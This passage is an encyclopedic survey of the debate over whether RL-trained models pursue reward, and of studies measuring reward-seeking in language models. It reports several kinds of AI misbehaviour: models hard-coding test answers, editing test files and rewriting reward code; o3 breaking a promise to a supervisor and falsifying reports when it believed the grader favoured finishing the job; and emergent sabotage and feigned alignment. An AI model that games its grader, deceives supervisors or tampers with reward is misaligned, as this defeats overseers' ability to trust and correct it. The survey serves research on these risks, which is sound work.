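Researchers add another layer of selection by trying many algorithms and keeping the ones that score well. This strengthens the pressure toward systems that care about reward, though again only where earning the reward and doing the task require different behavior. A researcher who picks the best of ten systems by score cannot tell whether the winner cares about the reward or the task.

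### Exploration and planning

For some reinforcement learning algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the learner will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that these proofs do not apply to realistic learners, which cannot try everything. A robot that tried every action, for example, would soon destroy itself. Suppose an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world. A learner that met the conditions of the proofs would discover it, and the drug's high value would spread back through every situation that leads to it, until the learner set off to get some. People can avoid this by never trying the drug.

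The policy gradient rule supports Turner here, because an action the learner never takes earns no reward and so gets no direct reinforcement. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a learner might still come to pursue reward if it receives its reward as an input. It may become curious about the number and wonder whether to try raising it, and training would then strengthen the answer "yes". Pope replied that training cannot strengthen an answer the learner never gives.

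But Oliver Sourbut noted that about half the purpose of good algorithms is to get learners to explore enough, and that a network can also generalize to actions it has never tried. A system that has learned to please graders in many small ways might try to take control of the grader without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. Reward is the target of a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, because its programmers designed it that way. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward, would take control of its reward channel, but doubts that real systems trained by reinforcement learning will come to resemble it.

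Jacob Cannell objected that an agent that avoids a reward because it foresees how the reward would change it must be good at predicting the future. It could then also predict that taking the reward would earn it more reward, so he expected the agent to take it. Turner answered that people noticed how vices feed on themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry. Neither argument settles what the agent does with its predictions, which depends on its design. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward and describes designs that remove that reason. For example, a planner that judges every imagined future by its *present* reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function.

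Others think these exceptions cover so many cases that little of the rule is left. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum in 2024, cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Language models are hard to classify. Developers often train them with policy gradient methods, so the 2023 note does not exclude them. But they can also reason at length before they act, and they could plan in words how to get a high score.

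### The algorithm and the policy

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent", which can mean either the training algorithm or the policy it produces. One commenter on Turner's essay proposed always specifying which is meant. A policy gradient algorithm searches for policies that earn more reward, but the resulting policy may not pursue reward itself, just as a dog breeder may select for obedience without the dogs caring about the breeder's standards.

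The confusion can be hard to clear up even in person. In a later comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner recalls questioning the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk and finding him incredulous. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant only that *training* looks for policies with high reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the trained policies themselves would keep maximizing reward in new situations.

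Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk objected that the distinction was not new, because their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* had separated the training objective from the trained model's objective. Turner replied that many researchers who accepted this in principle still slipped into assuming that trained agents want reward.

### Specification gaming and the 2025 follow-up

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks. A model asked to write a function that passed certain tests might write the expected answers directly into the code. People asked Turner whether this proved the essay wrong. In a follow-up posted on 19 December 2025, Turner answered that it did not, because this is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal requirements of a scored task in a way its designers did not intend.

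Google DeepMind (2020) compares specification gaming to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. The student has not broken into the school's computer to change the grade. Similarly, a model that writes in the expected answers has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it may not be trying to increase its reward. Turner blames the confusion on the term "reward hacking", which a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues used for both gaming a task and tampering with the reward. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), one common meaning of the term covers only behaviour that scored well under the reward used in training, so nobody can identify it without knowing how the model was trained.

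The distinction is fair, but it does not settle what motivates a model that cheats. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing *Reward is not the optimization target*, agrees with Turner that reward is not a trained system's goal by definition, but counts the cheating on tests as a real case of reward-seeking and expects various forms of it to be very likely. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably tell these possibilities apart.

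Turner also withdrew an argument made in 2022, that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the system would not yet know what reward was. This may hold for a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner had said in 2022 that the effect of this earlier training still needed analysis.

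Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022. A model might also learn from its training text that smart AIs always chase reward, and then behave that way itself. And developers can give language models whatever priorities they choose more easily than Turner expected, and those could include reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself turn a system into a reward optimizer, and cites an experiment in which a model very rarely tampered with its own reward.

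The follow-up sets out what would prove this prediction wrong. It would take a published result in which a system, given a clear choice between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting more reward, chooses the reward in over 70% of cases, across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A second, stricter prediction requires evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about badly behaved AI, such as a repeat of the result in a model trained without any text about AI.

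This test is narrower than the 2022 definition because it requires influencing the signal. A model might work out what its grader rewards and produce that at the expense of the task, without deceiving the grader or tampering with the reward function. If it did so reliably, it would be a reward optimizer by the 2022 definition, but Turner's prediction would still stand.

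## Tests of reward-seeking in language models

Suppose a developer trains a language model to write programs, and a *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's output, accepts every program that works. A model whose goal is to complete the task will write working programs, and so will a model whose goal is a high score from the grader. The two earn the same scores as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, so testing them on more tasks of the same kind won't distinguish them. An experimenter has to create a task where completing it and getting a high score require different behavior, much as Adams and Dickinson had to make the food unappealing to learn why a rat was pressing a lever.

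### Goals that nobody intended

In a well-known example of a trained agent with the wrong goal, Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022 rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right. Running right had earned full reward in training, so training had not corrected the behavior.

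Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and in most cases then trained them on a second object. Afterwards each agent had to choose between two objects, often ones it had never seen. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the others. Agents still favoured features of their first goal after the second stage had stopped rewarding them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles blocking, where a rabbit that already relies on a tone learns little about an added light. Rescorla's work partly inspired the model Brown and Young use to predict an agent's choices.

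In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would seek the reward itself. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with simple flattery, and then gave them access to a mock-up of the code that computed their reward. The models sometimes rewrote that code without being directly trained to, but in well under 1% of some 33,000 trials. We can infer little about more ordinary decisions from this low rate, because a model could care a great deal about its grader's opinion and still leave the code alone.

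### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a test for those ordinary decisions. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

Models sometimes reveal reward-seeking in their written reasoning. A user asked one version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and o3 gave an even number. However, a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed how they behaved.

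The researchers taught the model a claim about what the grader likes by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the claim is true. Stating the claim in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may not believe it, or may recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. The researchers also kept out any description of an AI system acting on the claim, since the model might have copied that behavior.

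Changing only a model's belief about the grader is also not enough to show reward-seeking, because a model that adopts a code style after learning that the grader likes it may have assumed that users like it too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that European law favoured one style, it concluded that the leadership must support European law and switched to that style.

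Each set of documents therefore gives the grader and some other party opposite preferences. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences reversed, and the researchers compare the two:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and the other party prefers B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and the other party prefers A

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, doesn't affect whether the code works.

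To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model had also favored the grader before this training, so comparing two versions of a model is more reliable than using a single score.

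### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied the test to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so o3 had not just become more likely to follow anyone the documents described. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

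The researchers then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the job finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
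| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that preferred honesty and OpenAI leaders who wanted the job finished. Before training on any documents, it had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader wanted honesty had a large effect, while learning that the grader wanted the job finished had little. The early version became more honest with either set of documents, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

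This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would score well, but it doesn't show why. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might value approval for its own sake or seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and that their measure cannot distinguish the two. The difference would matter once the grader was gone, because a model that sought approval as a means would have no reason to keep seeking it.

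They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. A model may think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in conversation. Their tasks were mostly short, and the trend comes from a single training run. Turner's prediction requires a choice between the task and the reward, but o3 did not face that choice because it finished the task by breaking the promise.

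### What a model learns from cheating

Reward-seeking is different from cheating, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates the two with a few short cases. A boat in a video game that spins in circles collecting points is cheating, but it isn't seeking reward in this sense because it has no concept of a grader. A language model that considers writing the expected answers into its code, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without cheating.

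Still, a model that cheats in many different ways is probably taking its grader into account, so Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Redwood's staff already had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

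How developers describe cheating to a model can affect what else it learns from cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

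The model did much the same thing for much the same reward in both cases, but learned different things. This is hard to explain with the original law of effect, which covers only the situation, the response and the satisfaction. One explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthens the model's picture of itself as something that breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not. But the remedy has limits. Højmark and colleagues cite later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies could leave the misbehaviour in place but hide it until certain cues appeared.

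### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt, made during a training course, to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3. The effect did not appear. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, supplies the reward. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developer, the research institute Ai2, has published versions from before and after RLVR.

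The two models differ in ways that could explain this. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published the size of o3. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and its gap barely changed even after training that rewarded cheating. The models were also trained differently. Olmo 3 learns from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers before its reinforcement learning begins, while the o3 versions came from a long run devoted to capability.

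According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrote that it might be under test. Training on example answers had raised this awareness earlier, and training on pairs of answers had then almost eliminated it. Olmo models can also pick up broad misbehaviour from cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* looks for MacDiarmid's effect in open models, and Olmo-7b was among the most misaligned. However, Olmo 3 may have learned only to notice tests, not to try to please whoever marks them.

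The documents are another possible cause. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents were poor. The Olmo result therefore counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, but provides little evidence about o3.

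Two days after it appeared, Meinke, who had supervised the o3 study, wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Evidence from other developers gives this some support. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which shows that the representation had some effect on what the model did. But one upward trend, one null result and scattered evidence of this kind are not enough to show convergence.

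### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy mathematical model to explore why some training runs might produce reward-seekers and others might not. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't. Training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common, and both kinds improve with practice.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. In 20 of them it reasons about what the grader will accept, and 90% of these succeed. In the other 80 it uses methods suited to the particular task, and 60% succeed. That makes 18 successes from reasoning about the grader and 48 from task-specific methods. If training made each kind of attempt as common as its share of the successes, reasoning about the grader would rise from 20% of attempts to 27%, and after another round to 36%. But the task-specific methods also get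 better with practice, and if their success rate catches up early enough, the rise stops.

Models learn task-specific methods more slowly when their training tasks are varied. If 1,000 practice attempts are all on one kind of task, a method suited to that task gets up to 1,000 rounds of practice. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific method gets at most 10. Working out what the grader will accept could be useful on every kind of task, so it may still get up to 1,000 rounds, provided that what the model learns about one grader carries over to the next.

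In the toy model, reasoning about the grader can also prevail when it is rare before training, if the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer the reasoning is, the more kinds of task are needed, and the relation is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if reasoning that was ten times rarer needed three times as many kinds of task, reasoning that was a hundred times rarer would need about nine times as many.

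*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, replaces such stories with measurement. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on different models and training setups. They want such measurements to be a shared basis for testing arguments about why traits spread, and the argument about variety could be tested this way.

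*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation splits the change in a trait into selection, where answers with the trait earn more reward, and transmission, where the trait changes within the same answer. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the researchers froze part of the network so that a given answer always had the same trait scores. Only selection could then change the averages, and the equation predicted those changes accurately. This kind of selection can spread a trait that is only correlated with reward. For example, if a model tends to check its work when it mentions the grader, and the checking earns the reward, the mentions can spread too. Skinner explained his pigeons' rituals in much the same way.

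The weak point in the argument about variety is that it applies to any general skill, such as arithmetic, which one commenter on *Physics of RL* gave as an example. Reading instructions carefully and working out what the user wants would also help in every kind of task. Training favors reward-seeking over that habit only where reward-seeking scores better, which happens when graders make mistakes or reward something other than what the user asked for. The toy model assumes such an advantage. So the accuracy of graders may matter as much as the variety of tasks. The o3 results cannot settle this because they compare early and late versions from one run. A proper test would vary the range of tasks while holding the amount of training fixed.

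### How the tests compare with devaluation

Outcome devaluation and the belief-change test have much the same design. Each changes what the learner expects an action to bring while the learner isn't performing it, then checks whether the action changes. The rats became ill with the lever out of reach, and o3 was trained on documents that contained no examples of a model acting on them. Each test also has a comparison that received the reverse treatment, the rats that were ill after the free food and the copy of o3 with the preferences reversed.

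But the two tests change different parts of the expectation. Illness makes the rat stop valuing the food, though it still knows how to get it. The documents change which action the model expects to earn the grader's approval, without making that approval less attractive. A rat that keeps pressing the lever for food it now refuses to eat is acting from habit. A model that doesn't change its behaviour could also be acting from habit, but it might instead care more about users than about the grader, or fail to recall the documents while it works. Højmark and colleagues found that models often answered direct questions about the documents correctly but then didn't use the information in a coding task.

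The belief-change test also further trains the same network that produces the model's actions. Training on thousands of documents about graders could make a model think about graders more. Comparing early and late versions of o3 helps, since both received the same documents. But the researchers did not compare the models before and after this training on a broad range of unrelated tasks, so they cannot rule out side effects.

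A closer version of the rat experiment may be possible. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose one to study compulsive behaviour. An AI agent would learn to respond to cues for reward. One copy would get a little training, and an otherwise identical copy would get much more. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent so or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback.

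If only the copy with long training kept responding, and it could still identify which response earned which outcome, that would suggest an excessively strong habit. If both copies kept responding and neither could reliably identify which response earned which outcome, the problem would be in their ability to pursue goals. However, a language model might produce the first pattern because its training text describes it. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore describe the same training history to an untrained copy and see whether it behaved the same way. They would also switch off the part of the network that links cue to response, if they could find it, and check whether the agent became sensitive to the outcome again.

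Such an experiment could show whether an agent acts from habit. Like the experiments with nauseating food, it would not show whether an agent that stopped had wanted the outcome or the reward. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to remove the reward while keeping the task worth doing, and in a separate condition keep the reward while making the task no longer worth doing.
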